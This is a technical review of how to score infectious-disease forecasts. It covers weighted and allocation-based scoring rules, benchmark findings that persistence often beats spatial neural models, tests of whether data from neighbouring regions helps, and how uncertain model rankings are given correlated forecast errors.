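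No competitor should be able to control which forecasts fall into each group. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing two rainfall systems, A and B, on heavy rain of at least 20 mm an hour. If the agency scores every hour in which either system forecast 20 mm, B's developers can sometimes gain by forecasting exactly 20 mm when they expect that number to beat A's forecast, because doing so brings the hour into the comparison. If the agency scores only hours in which A forecast 20 mm, A's developers can avoid every comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. Recent growth, the season, or an alarm run by the benchmark's organisers would be safer criteria.

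Grouping weeks by their forecasts is still a good way to check one model's calibration. Across the weeks when a model forecast about 200 cases, the average outcome should be about 200 cases.

Alarms start late, so the first weeks of an outbreak, when a warning is most valuable, usually fall into the "alarm off" group, where the many quiet weeks dilute their effect on the score.

### Weighting high outcomes

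Scores can also emphasise high case counts without dropping any weeks. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the count will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) is 1 for z above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. In effect, the score adds up the squared errors in the forecast probabilities of exceeding each level above the threshold.

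With a threshold of 150, the three forecasts from the first example score as follows. Lower is better.

| Forecast | If 100 cases follow | If 200 cases follow | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 200, 80% chance of 100 | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| Certainly 100 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Certainly 200 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

Forecasting the true probabilities now gets the best expected score, because false alarms in quiet weeks also count. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with the threshold set at the top 5%, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

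Hubs could compute nearly the same thing from the forecasts they already collect by replacing every quantile and outcome below the threshold with the threshold itself, then calculating the WIS as usual. The forecast in the earlier WIS example, with a median of 30 admissions, scored 5.5 when the outcome was 40. A threshold of 35 lowers that score to 3.0. If the outcome is 20, the same threshold lowers the score from 5.5 to 0.4, so the quiet week still counts a little.

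Researchers have also adapted the logarithmic score. The censored likelihood score is −log f(y) when the outcome y is above the threshold r, and −log F(r) when it is below. It therefore depends on the shape of the forecast distribution above the threshold, but only on the total probability below it.

Another family, outcome-weighted scores, applies only when the outcome is above the threshold. These scores take the part of the forecast above the threshold, rescale it to add up to 100%, and score the result. They are proper, but on their own they ignore how likely the forecaster thought a surge was, so a forecaster who gave a surge a 1% chance can tie with one who gave it 90% if they agreed on how large it would be. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) solves this by adding a proper score for the probability of crossing the threshold.

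All these methods need a threshold, ideally chosen before anyone sees the results. A fixed number of cases would emphasise high levels rather than rises. But the threshold can vary between forecasts, as long as it depends only on what was known at the forecast origin. Setting it 10% above the latest value, for example, would make the score emphasise growth.

When the weight covers only a middle range, such as 150 to 200 cases, the threshold-weighted CRPS also depends on how the forecast divides the remaining probability between values above and below that range, according to *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022).

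### Do weighted scores tell models apart?

Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighted scores are much better at detecting which of two forecasters is superior. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, when one forecaster has the true distribution, no test is more powerful than one based on the ratio of the two forecasts' likelihoods, which is almost the same as comparing their ordinary logarithmic scores. Weighting the scores toward outbreaks discards evidence from the rest of the data.

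In simulations with 100 observations, they also compared two imperfect forecasters, one of which was closer to the truth. The weighted scores sometimes helped, but when the true distribution had a heavy upper tail, meaning very high values were relatively common, the tests increasingly favoured the worse forecaster as the threshold rose.

This happens because few or no observations exceed a very high threshold. In the example above, suppose one forecaster correctly gives a surge a 20% chance and another gives it 5%. In every week without a surge, the correct forecaster scores 2 and the other scores 0.125. There is about an 11% chance of ten weeks in a row without a surge, and a benchmark that covered only those weeks would pick the wrong forecaster. A short epidemic series with one large wave has a similar problem.

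Holzmann and Klar replied that these simulations missed the purpose of weighting. In most of them, the forecasters either did equally well outside the region of interest or were wrong by similar amounts on both sides of its boundary. An agency that cares only about surges wants to ignore errors elsewhere, even if one model is much worse there. They simulated two forecasters, one wrong only about low values and the other only about high values. Weighted scores favoured the one that was right about high values, while unweighted scores couldn't separate them. They also proved that, among tests that use only the forecast in the region of interest, the one based on the censored likelihood score is the most powerful.

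For example, they compared two models' forecasts of Deutsche Bank's daily share returns on 1,525 days, using a test statistic for which values above about 2 or below about −2 are significant. With the ordinary logarithmic score, the statistic was −0.39, so neither model was clearly better. With the censored likelihood score on the worst 30% of days, it was 2.38, which favoured the model that allowed losses and gains to have different distributions.

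The two papers address different questions. The unweighted score is better for testing whether two models differ at all. A weighted score is worth adding if an agency would choose a model for its performance in surges and accept worse forecasts in quiet weeks, and if the data contain enough surges to measure that performance.

### Splitting the squared error of point forecasts

Threshold-weighted scores are most useful for probability forecasts, but most SpatialEpiBench models produce a single number. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to adapt the usual methods to point forecasts. Taggart found one. It splits the squared error into two parts, S = S₁ + S₂, where S₁ emphasises values below a threshold a and S₂ emphasises values above it. For a forecast x and an outcome y,

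S₂(x, y) = (y − a)² 1{y ≥ a} − (x − a)² 1{x ≥ a} − 2(y − x)(x − a) 1{x ≥ a}

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. S₂ is zero when the forecast and the outcome are both below the threshold. Both parts are consistent for the mean, so forecasters can't expect to improve their score by submitting anything other than the mean.

In the first example, with a threshold of 110 cases, or 10% growth, the expected scores are:

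| Forecast | Whole squared error | Above 110 (S₂) | Below 110 (S₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, 120 | 1,600 | 1,520 | 80 |
| Persistence, 100 | 2,000 | 1,620 | 380 |
| Always 200 | 8,000 | 7,920 | 80 |

The ideal forecast has the best S₂, and S₂ penalizes "always 200" for its false alarms. With a threshold of 150, the ideal forecast and persistence tie at 500, because neither forecasts more than 150.

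Taggart links this to decisions by considering many users who each act when the forecast exceeds their own trigger level. S₂ is proportional to their regret, the loss compared with acting on a perfect forecast, averaged over all triggers above the threshold. Someone who acts only above 150 cases would make the same decision whether the forecast was 100 or 120.

In a test with 10,000 simulated outcomes, Taggart compared a system that was accurate at low values and poor at high ones with a system that was equally accurate throughout. Their overall squared errors were 4.14 and 4.02, not a significant difference. The first system's error was 3.53 above the threshold and 0.61 below it, while the second's was 1.36 above and 2.65 below. A Murphy diagram, which plots average regret against the trigger level, shows which system is better to use at each level, so a benchmark doesn't have to rely on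 a single threshold.

The weights can rise gradually from 0 to 1. For daily rainfall in Sydney, Taggart raised the weight from 0 at 35.8 mm, which rain exceeds about 12 times a year, to 1 at 42.2 mm, which it exceeds about 6 times a year. A benchmark could set each region's thresholds from earlier data in the same way.

SpatialEpiBench could calculate all this from stored forecasts. The squared-error version assumes that models forecast the mean, but Taggart provides equivalents for medians and other quantiles.

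### The probability of a rise

Agencies could also ask directly for the probability of an event, such as admissions being at least 20% higher in two weeks than they are now. The Brier score of such a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance is 0.2, the expected score is 0.16 for stating 0.2, 0.20 for stating 0 and 0.80 for stating 1.

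Some scores that look reasonable can reward forecasters for misstating the probability of an outbreak. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* warns against the linear score, which awards p points if an outbreak occurs and 1 − p if it doesn't, where p is the forecast probability of an outbreak. If the true probability is 0.2, forecasting 0.2 earns 0.68 points on average, while forecasting 0 earns 0.80.

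Recall is the share of actual outbreaks that a model forecast. It has the same weakness as scoring only outbreaks, because a model that always forecasts an outbreak has perfect recall. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of forecast records that happened. HRES had higher precision than the AI models at the same level of recall.

A yes-or-no event, such as a rise of at least 20%, is easy to explain, but a rise of 21% then counts the same as a tripling. Agencies may need several thresholds, such as 20%, 50% and 100%.

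### Scores based on a decision

Some agencies may have good reason to prefer forecasts that look too high. Suppose every case needs a bed, preparing a bed costs 1 unit, and each patient without a bed costs 10. In the region with a 20% chance of 200 cases, preparing 100 beds has an expected cost of 300, preparing 120 costs 280, and preparing 200 costs 200. The agency should therefore prepare 200 beds, even though 200 is far too high as a forecast of the mean.

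The agency should then ask for a different number instead of scoring only the outbreaks. If a bed costs C and a missing bed causes a loss of L, the best number of beds to prepare is the quantile at level 1 − C/L, here the 90th percentile. A quantile score at that level uses every week and penalises a forecast nine times as much for being one bed too low as for being one bed too high.

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, extend this idea to several regions that share a limited supply. For each forecast, they work out how it would divide K beds, and then count the patients who go without:

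1. Choose the allocation with the lowest expected unmet need according to the forecast. This gives every region the same forecast probability of having enough beds.
2. Once the outcome is known, add up the unmet need in all regions.
3. Subtract the need that nobody could have met, because the total was greater than K.

If region i needs yᵢ beds and receives xᵢ, the score is

Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, Σ yᵢ − K)

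Here is one of their examples with the numbers multiplied by ten. A forecast gives each of two regions an exponential distribution of bed need, with means of 10 and 40. If 100 beds are available, the best split is 20 and 80, which gives each region an 86% chance of having enough. The regions turn out to need 10 and 100, so 20 patients go without a bed. Perfect foresight would have left 10 without, so the score is the difference, 10. If only 50 beds are available, the split is 10 and 40, and 60 patients go without. Perfect foresight would also have left 60 without, so the score is 0.

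Doubling both averages in a forecast would leave the division of beds and the score unchanged. The allocation score measures how well a model predicts where the need will be greatest, not how well it predicts the total.

The score also gives outbreaks more weight without excluding other periods. Gerding and colleagues applied it to two-week-ahead forecasts of US COVID-19 admissions during the first Omicron wave, assuming the states had 15,000 beds to share. The average score was below 100 in early December 2021 and late February 2022, when there were enough beds. Scores were highest when the need was close to 15,000 and poor allocation did the most harm.

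For 3 January 2022, the model with the second-best WIS had the third-worst allocation score among ten models. It came closer to the actual numbers in many states, but sent too many beds to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too few to Florida and California. The rankings over 13 weeks were more alike, as these selected results show:

| Method | Mean allocation score | Mean WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 389 | 70 |
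| Beds in proportion to population | 464 | – |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| Hub baseline (repeats the latest value) | 594 | 93 |

JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, an ensemble from another team, had the best WIS but only the fourth-best allocation score of the nine forecasting models. No individual team's model allocated beds better than simply dividing them in proportion to population, although the hub ensemble did.

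Gerding and colleagues used a hypothetical, much simplified allocation in which every missing bed counts the same, moving beds costs nothing and only one day matters. The method assumes that the allocation doesn't change how many people fall ill, so it doesn't suit vaccines. The result also depends on the supply, K, though averaging the score over a range of supplies reduces this problem.

The score can also be improper when applied to old forecasts. The hub had collected only 23 quantiles per forecast, so Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution. They show that the score is proper if forecasters know this procedure in advance, but not if someone applies it afterwards. A hub could avoid the problem by announcing the number of beds before the season and asking teams to submit their allocations with their forecasts.

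## What have such benchmarks found, and do neighbouring regions help?

SpatialEpiBench's main finding is that repeating the last observed value beats most more elaborate methods, including networks given a map of which regions share a border. The map may not be why these networks do worse, because they also differ from the simpler methods in many other ways.

### Results against persistence

Every method in the main comparison beat persistence in fewer than half of its forecasts, often far fewer. Ties count as losses, so long runs of zeros lower this share. But Lyu and colleagues also found that almost every method had a substantially higher RMSE than persistence, which ties can't explain.

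On influenza-like illness, every method did worse than persistence one week ahead, but some did slightly better than persistence four weeks ahead. Flu activity usually changes little in a week, so the last value is hard to improve on. On doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, no method clearly beat persistence. Performance on that series was erratic, especially 7, 14 and 28 days ahead, probably because of weekday effects. At those horizons persistence repeats a value from the same day of the week, so it reproduces the weekly pattern without learning it.

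Scoring only the outbreak intervals gave similar results. All but two methods were significantly worse than persistence, with errors up to 12% higher, and adjacency-informed models did especially badly. The 12% is surprisingly small, because in a separate summary the spatial models' errors average 1.8 times those of persistence over 12 datasets from the COVID-19 years. Lyu and colleagues may have averaged the errors differently for the two figures, or the 12% may be the extra error during outbreaks compared with all periods, which they also plot. The models forecast too low during outbreaks, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do so when a benchmark selects weeks by their outcome.

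### Live forecasts of COVID-19 cases

Forecasters working live during the pandemic also struggled to beat a simple rule. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that teams submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub between July 2020 and December 2021. The forecasts covered the country, states and counties, one to four weeks ahead. The hub's baseline was persistence with prediction intervals added.

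Of 22 teams' models, 7 had a better relative WIS than this baseline for states, and 11 did for the national total. The paper's abstract gives a more favourable summary, reporting that most case forecasts beat the baseline. Only the hub's median ensemble and one team's ensemble, LNQ-ens1, at least matched the baseline in every state. LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

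Most models did better relative to the baseline at peaks and troughs than while cases were rising or falling. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome less than half the time. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of April 1, 2026* (2026) notes that flu forecasts again became less accurate during rapid changes that season.

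The hub teams and SpatialEpiBench both used Johns Hopkins University's counts of US cases. The hub teams worked with the counts available each week and could add any other data, while SpatialEpiBench gives every model finalised data and one signal. Lopez and colleagues also found that the baseline beat most teams in rising and falling phases only because its intervals were wider. Persistence had no such advantage in SpatialEpiBench, which scores single-number forecasts.

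The hub results can't show whether spatial data helped. Of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, seven used mobility data, but the teams described their methods briefly and changed them over time. The researchers therefore recommend using stable historical data for ablation, which means removing one feature of a model at a time and measuring the effect.

SpatialEpiBench doesn't include an ensemble, the kind of forecast that did best in the hub. Its designers could add one with little extra computation by taking the median of the stored forecasts.

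### Adding epidemic knowledge

General-purpose networks start with no knowledge of how diseases spread. Lyu and colleagues tested four additions that can supply some, each of which works with any of the neural methods and with DLinear:

- Calendar terms correct each forecast for the target's day of the week, or its week of the year for weekly data.
- A filtered training loss ignores zeros and outliers while the model trains.
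- A compartmental term trains the network to make a second forecast from epidemic equations, and penalises it when that forecast is wrong.
- An epidemiologically informed neural network (EINN) learns a curve that follows epidemic equations, and the forecaster trains to agree with it as well as with the data.

Two of the three versions of the compartmental term use the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and removed people. Suppose a region of 1 million people has 800,000 susceptible and 1,000 infectious. With a transmission rate of 0.3 a day and a recovery rate of 0.2, the model predicts 0.3 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 240 new infections and 200 recoveries, so 1,040 people are infectious the next day. To include other regions, Lyu and colleagues replace the 1,000 with an average over linked regions. If that average is 2,000, the model predicts 480 new infections.

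The network estimates the two rates from the same 12 observations it uses for its main forecast. One SIR version forecasts counts and the other forecasts rates per head. The third version replaces the day-by-day equations with a matrix that gives the effect of each region's current cases on every other region's future cases.

Calendar terms and the filtered loss reduced RMSE by more than 20% for some pairs of method and dataset. Where the compartmental terms and EINN helped, they usually reduced it by 5–15%. But no addition helped for every method and dataset, and adding one to a model without checking whether it helped made the model worse more often than better.

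Lyu and colleagues then searched for the best combination for each method and dataset, which lowered RMSE by 9% on average and raised win rates by 15%. Some methods now beat persistence, even on the difficult US case data, but many still lost to it. Adjacency-informed models had no consistent advantage over univariate ones. Choosing the additions specifically for outbreaks didn't change this.

The 9% is optimistic, as the researchers acknowledge, because it assumes that someone had picked the right combination in advance. If the additions combine freely, with at most one compartmental term, each method has 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible versions. If none of them had any real effect but each changed the RMSE at random with a standard deviation of 4.4%, the best of the 32 would still look about 9% better on average. Some of the gains are probably real, but an agency would have to choose a combination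 using earlier data and would gain less.

### How to test whether a map helps

The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the map of borders. STGCN and DLinear, for example, differ in their layers, number of weights and the kinds of pattern they can learn, as well as in their use of neighbouring regions. If STGCN does worse, any of these differences could be the reason.

Researchers can test whether neighbouring regions help by removing the links between regions, retraining the model with everything else unchanged, and comparing the results. In a graph network, they can do this by linking each region only to itself. This keeps the same layers, but a region's forecast no longer depends on recent data from elsewhere.

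Merging data from neighbours can help some regions and harm others. In the first invented example, the week 4 admissions were 34 in North, 14 in Centre and 8 in South. Averaging each region with its neighbours gives week 5 forecasts of 24, 18.7 and 11, while the actual values were 52, 22 and 10. The forecasts for Centre and South are better than persistence, but North's is much worse because the average pulls it towards a region where the wave hasn't started. The MAE rises from 9.3 with persistence to 10.8. A trained network can learn a better rule than plain averaging, but it needs enough data.

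Removing the map measures the combined value of all the information from other regions. Other replacements answer narrower questions:

| Replace the border map with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Links from each region only to itself | Whether other regions' recent data help at all |
| A shuffled map with the same number of links | Whether it matters which regions are linked |
| The national average | Whether neighbours add anything beyond the general trend |
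| Links based on travel | Whether borders are a poor substitute for contact |

Researchers can easily leave some spatial information in a model they mean to test without it. GTS and MTGNN learn links between regions from the data, so removing only the border map would leave those links in place. The compartmental term can also use the map, so even DLinear is not strictly univariate when trained with a term that does. If they tuned the model's settings only with the map, the version without it is at a disadvantage.

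A network without a map can still use one set of weights for all 51 regions, so a wave in Texas during training affects how it later forecasts Ohio. This counts as learning from other regions, even though the forecast doesn't require current data from them.

### A search for a better use of the map

Lyu and colleagues ran this kind of test on a model designed by TusoAI, a system in which a language model (here Claude 4.5 Haiku) repeatedly rewrites a method's code to improve its score. They gave it a simple graph network with calendar terms as a starting point, instructed it to use adjacency between regions, and limited the search to 24 hours and $20.

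The system tried more than 250 ways of representing adjacency, such as smoothing across borders and combining data from neighbours of neighbours, and judged each by its improvement over persistence on influenza-like illness. Lyu and colleagues then tested the chosen design on all 11 main datasets. It beat persistence on six of them, including four where the best existing adjacency-informed method had not beaten the univariate baselines.

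When the researchers removed every spatial component from the design, it kept much of the improvement and beat the full design on many datasets. The version without the map still had the calendar terms, the other features and the shared weights. This is fairly strong evidence against the border map, because the search had optimised the design with the map and didn't separately optimise the version without it.

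The search ran only once, on a single disease, with a small and inexpensive language model. Flu tends to rise in many states at the same time, so a search on flu data may miss ways of using borders that would work for a new virus spreading from one region to the next. Influenza-like illness is also one of the 11 test datasets, so the result there isn't independent of the search. Martinson and colleagues found that Google's ensemble, written by automated search, matched or beat CDC's in live use, but that comparison doesn't show whether neighbouring regions helped.

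### Smaller regions, Italy and RSV

States may be too large for shared borders to help much with forecasting, so Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on daily COVID-19 cases in 295 hospital referral regions, which can cross state lines. The table gives the RMSE for forecasts seven days ahead.

| Regions | Persistence | DLinear | Best adjacency-informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (states and D.C.) | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.859 (EpiGNN) |
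| 295 (referral regions) | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.845 (STGCN) |

The best adjacency-informed model was 8.5% worse than persistence for states and 4.6% worse for referral regions, so using finer regions wasn't enough to beat persistence. But this comparison covers only one disease and a seven-day horizon, at which persistence is strong. Neither scale's comparison included a version of the best model without its adjacency map.

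Kim, Pasco and colleagues (2026), in *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States*, forecast the share of emergency department visits due to flu in 173 metropolitan areas. Forecasts based on local data beat forecasts derived from state data at one, two and three weeks ahead. This result supports collecting data for smaller areas, but it doesn't show that a forecast for one area improves when the model also receives data from a neighbouring area.

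The two supplementary disease datasets gave opposite results. For daily COVID-19 cases in 20 Italian regions, persistence did best. ARIMA's RMSE was 2% higher, and that of the best adjacency-informed model, STGCN, was 42% higher. For weekly RSV hospitalisations, persistence came last:

| Method | RMSE on RSV hospitalisations |
|---|---|
| Automated design without the map | 0.687 |
| STGCN | 0.753 |
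| DLinear | 0.895 |
| Persistence | 0.988 |

STGCN's error was 24% lower than persistence's and 16% lower than DLinear's, but the best model was a neural network that didn't use a map of the regions. The RSV data are also a poor test of whether neighbouring regions help, since they cover only parts of 14 states. In a random set of 14 states, each would have about one neighbour in the data, instead of the usual four or five.

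### Seasonal diseases, where STGCN does well

STGCN also had the lowest RMSE on influenza-like illness in the test of longer histories, about a quarter below that of persistence. This is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, in which every method did worse than persistence one week ahead and a few did slightly better at four weeks. One possible explanation is that the lower RMSE comes from a version of STGCN with calendar terms, which give the network the time of year it is forecasting. Repeating last year's value did equally well, so much of the gain could come from knowing the season.

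Lyu and colleagues also compare univariate and spatial models by type of data, dividing their errors by those of persistence:

| Datasets | Spatial models | Univariate models |
|---|---|---|
| All weekly data (3 datasets) | 1.158 | 0.922 |
| Deaths and influenza-like illness (2) | 1.336 | 0.915 |
| RSV (1) | 0.802 | 0.731 |
| Influenza-like illness (1) | 0.871 | 0.759 |
| COVID-19 years (12) | 1.817 | 1.159 |

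They state that the univariate score is lower in every group, but the rows are inconsistent for RSV. The three weekly datasets (deaths, influenza-like illness and RSV) have a mean univariate score of 0.922, so their scores total 2.766. Deaths and influenza-like illness average 0.915 and account for 1.830 of this, which leaves 0.936 for RSV, not the published 0.731. The same subtraction in the spatial column gives 0.802, which matches the published figure.

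If 0.936 is right, the spatial models did better than the univariate ones on RSV, which fits STGCN's clear lead over DLinear. If the row for the COVID-19 years is also correct, a similar calculation from the table's other rows gives a univariate score of about 0.97 for influenza-like illness, against 0.871 for the spatial models.

Networks that receive a border map may have a real advantage over simple univariate models on the two seasonal diseases, although a network without a map did even better on RSV. Nobody has published results for STGCN without its map on these data, so we don't know whether the map contributed to its wins.

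### Neighbouring states or the national average?

The most informative test of whether neighbouring regions help uses much simpler models. Thivierge, Rumack and Townes (2024) forecast influenza-like illness two weeks ahead in the 50 US states. They titled the study *Does spatial information improve influenza forecasting?*, and *Epidemics* published it in 2025 as *Does spatial information improve forecasting of influenza-like illness?*

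Their basic model is a regression fitted separately to each state. It uses the state's own values from the latest three weeks:

forecast for week t + 2 = μ + β₀ x(t) + β₁ x(t − 1) + β₂ x(t − 2)

Here x is the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, and the model learns μ and the β values from past data. A second version adds two terms for each bordering state, one for each of the last two weekly changes. Each term is 1 if illness rose by more than 0.05 percentage points, −1 if it fell by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used the direction of change because differences in reporting make levels hard to compare between states. A third version uses the same two terms for the US average instead of the neighbours, and a fourth uses both.

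They ran each version with linear regression, quantile regression (which forecasts the median) and Poisson regression (which is designed for counts). The data were the final revised figures from CDC's surveillance system for the 2010–11 to 2018–19 seasons. They used the first five seasons only for training. From 2015–16 onward, they refitted the models every week on all earlier in-season data, which gave 124 test weeks.

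All the state-by-state regressions beat persistence on average. Adding spatial information slightly improved RMSE and WIS for the linear and quantile regressions but not for the Poisson regressions, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Data from neighbouring states helped about as much as the US average did, which suggests that the improvement came from the general trend rather than from proximity.

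The benefit also varied by state and season. Spatial information consistently improved WIS for Hawaii and Idaho but consistently worsened forecasts for Nebraska. Idaho and Nebraska each border six states, so the number of neighbours can't explain the difference between them. Hawaii has no neighbours, so the researchers assigned it California, Oregon and Washington. Using those states improved Hawaii's forecast intervals but worsened its point forecasts. In 2016–17, the spatial versions became much more accurate during the most intense part of the season, then became less accurate after the peak.

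Thivierge and colleagues also fitted a single regression to all states together, without neighbour terms, and it was the only model that did worse than persistence. Sharing weights across states therefore does not always help. A regression with four coefficients cannot treat states differently, while a larger network can learn several patterns with the same weights.

These results differ from SpatialEpiBench's on the same surveillance system, where every method did worse than persistence one week ahead. The two studies used different horizons, training data and models. Thivierge and colleagues started with 156 in-season weeks of training data and added more, while SpatialEpiBench keeps only the latest 100 weeks, including summers. Their regression can also use the last three values to continue a rise, which SpatialEpiBench's ARIMA can't do because it uses only the latest value. A better univariate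 baseline would be harder for the spatial models to beat.

### Why do neighbours add so little?

One explanation is that regions rise together. A neighbour's data can be closely related to a region's future and still add almost nothing to the region's own data. Let r₁ be the correlation between a region's next value and its own latest value, r₂ the correlation between its next value and a neighbour's latest value, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two latest values. The share of variation that a linear forecast explains using both is

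R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 r₁ r₂ r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

| Neighbour | r₁ | r₂ | r₁₂ | R², own data only | R², both | Fall in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises at the same time | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.814 | 1% |
| Rises earlier | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 27% |

The results of Thivierge and colleagues fit this explanation, because the national average was as useful as the neighbours. *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City* (Yang, Olson and Shaman, 2016) found that flu epidemics in the city's boroughs were also highly synchronous, although they differed a lot in intensity.

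If this is the reason, neighbours should help most when a wave has reached some regions and not others. *Networked SIRS model with Kalman filter state estimation for epidemic monitoring* offers some support. It used a compartmental model that links countries through travel data to study influenza-like illness across Europe. Over whole epidemics, the linked model was only slightly better than a model that assumes everyone mixes evenly, but at the start and peak of waves it beat both that model and separate models of each country. This comparison can suffer from the forecaster's dilemma if the researchers chose the onsets and peaks from the finished record, so the result should be tested on periods chosen in advance.

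The linked model also coped better with missing data, a benefit that tests on finalised records can miss.

Another explanation is that borders are a poor stand-in for contact between people. Thivierge and colleagues note that Colorado and Oklahoma share a border but their population centres are far apart, so a rise in one may have little effect on the other. The European model, which used travel links, is consistent with this, but that study didn't compare travel links with borders in an otherwise identical model. Better contact data may not be enough, though. In the LRTrend study, averaging across regions linked by commuting or travel tended to make outbreak detection worse.

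The direct way to test whether neighbouring regions help is to train the same model on several graphs of how regions connect. *Mobility vs. Contiguity* (2025) does this for daily COVID-19 infection rates, comparing five graph designs based on shared borders, transport networks and mobility. Researchers also disagree about whether the useful part of travel data is the amount of movement or the structure of the network, according to Ilami, Cao and Heydari (2025) in *Network Topology Matters, But Not Always*, a study of Massachusetts towns in the first year of the pandemic.

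The third explanation is that 100 observations are too few for networks to learn from. Doubling the history didn't change which method was best on any of the five datasets tested, though the results omit the losing models' scores. The automated design without a map beat persistence on RSV with the same 100 observations, so a network can do well with a short history.

A short history could still prevent networks from learning which regions to link. Among 51 regions there are 51 × 50 = 2,550 possible one-way links, but at the longest daily horizons there are only about 40 to 50 dates to learn from. The regressions of Thivierge and colleagues had longer histories and only two extra terms per neighbour, and neighbours helped only slightly there too. So for seasonal flu in US states, a short history isn't the main reason that neighbours add little.

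For COVID-19, the evidence doesn't distinguish between the three explanations. Nobody has yet run Thivierge and colleagues' national-average test on the SpatialEpiBench case data. The variants reached different states at different times, so a neighbour's early rise could have been a real warning. For state-level flu forecasts, the national average helps about as much as data from bordering states. The average adds two coefficients to each state's regression, while the neighbours add 16 in Missouri and Tennessee, which each border eight states.

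## How certain is a ranking of models?

When forecasting US COVID-19 cases seven days ahead, DLinear had an RMSE 2.5% higher than that of persistence, 0.812 against 0.792. This small gap is uncertain even though each figure averages tens of thousands of forecasts, because those forecasts cover only a handful of waves. DLinear might have had the lower error on a different set of waves.

### Why thousands of forecasts can amount to a few

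A 28-day forecast made on Monday and one made on Tuesday share 27 of their 28 days, so an unexpected surge in those days makes both inaccurate. If daily changes are independent and normally distributed, the errors of 28-day persistence forecasts made on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.96. The average of a thousand successive squared errors is then only as precise as the average of about 54 independent ones. Errors at different horizons are also correlated, with a correlation of 0.98 between the 27-day and 28-day errors from the same origin.

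Regions also rise together. Omicron reached every US state within a few weeks, so the 51 errors for one day that January are closer to a single result than to 51. The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts that would give the same precision. If n forecasts fall into equal groups of m, such as waves, and any two results in the same group have correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

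### One lead, three intervals

Suppose a model and persistence each make daily forecasts for 50 regions during three 90-day waves, giving 13,500 region-days. The table shows the model's lead, which is how many admissions closer to the outcome its forecasts were, on average, than those of persistence.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Whole wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Wave 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
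| Wave 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The overall lead is 3 admissions. On single region-days it varies widely, with a standard deviation of 30.

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by drawing from the results at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and then averaging the sample. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The researcher has to decide what unit to draw, such as a month or a wave, and each drawn unit includes all its regions and days.

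| Unit drawn | Number of units | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Region-day | 13,500 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Month | 9 | about 1 to 5 |
| Wave | 3 | −1 to 6 |

Only the last interval includes zero. Drawing region-days assumes that a future epidemic will mix days from all three waves in about the same proportions, but an agency will face a fourth wave, which could resemble the third.

Even the last interval is too narrow. Each wave has a 1 in 27 (3.7%) chance of being drawn all three times, which is more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end. With three waves, the interval therefore always runs from the worst wave to the best. If results scatter symmetrically around the true average, all three waves fall on the same side of it 25% of the time, and the "95%" interval then misses it. An interval based on the t distribution, which allows for estimating the spread from only three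 numbers, runs from −6 to 12.

In this example ρ is only 0.014, yet the 13,500 region-days have an effective sample size of about 208. Using 295 hospital referral regions instead of 50 would add 66,000 region-days but raise the effective sample size only to 211. Adding waves would help much more. Even if the model had won all three waves, the evidence would be weak, because three tosses of a fair coin all match 25% of the time. The chance that all tosses match first falls below 5% at six tosses, so the model would need to win six waves out of six.

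### Months and horizons in SpatialEpiBench

Lyu and colleagues calculate their 95% intervals by resampling months. They then combine the results across horizons by meta-analysis, a method for averaging the results of separate studies. For some charts they also combine results across datasets or methods.

Resampling months is much better than resampling region-days. If each resampled month includes all its regions, the method accounts for states that rise together and for most of the overlap between neighbouring days. But it treats months in the same wave as independent, and in the example above that assumption determines whether the interval for the lead excludes zero.

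Combining horizons could narrow the intervals even more. Suppose a daily dataset gives 28 equally precise results, one per horizon. Treating them as independent makes the combined interval 5.3 times narrower than the interval for one horizon. If the results have a correlation of 0.8, the combined interval should be only about 10% narrower. Some forms of meta-analysis allow for such correlations, but Lyu and colleagues do not say which form they used. A simpler method is to average over all horizons within each resample, which accounts for the correlation without a formula.

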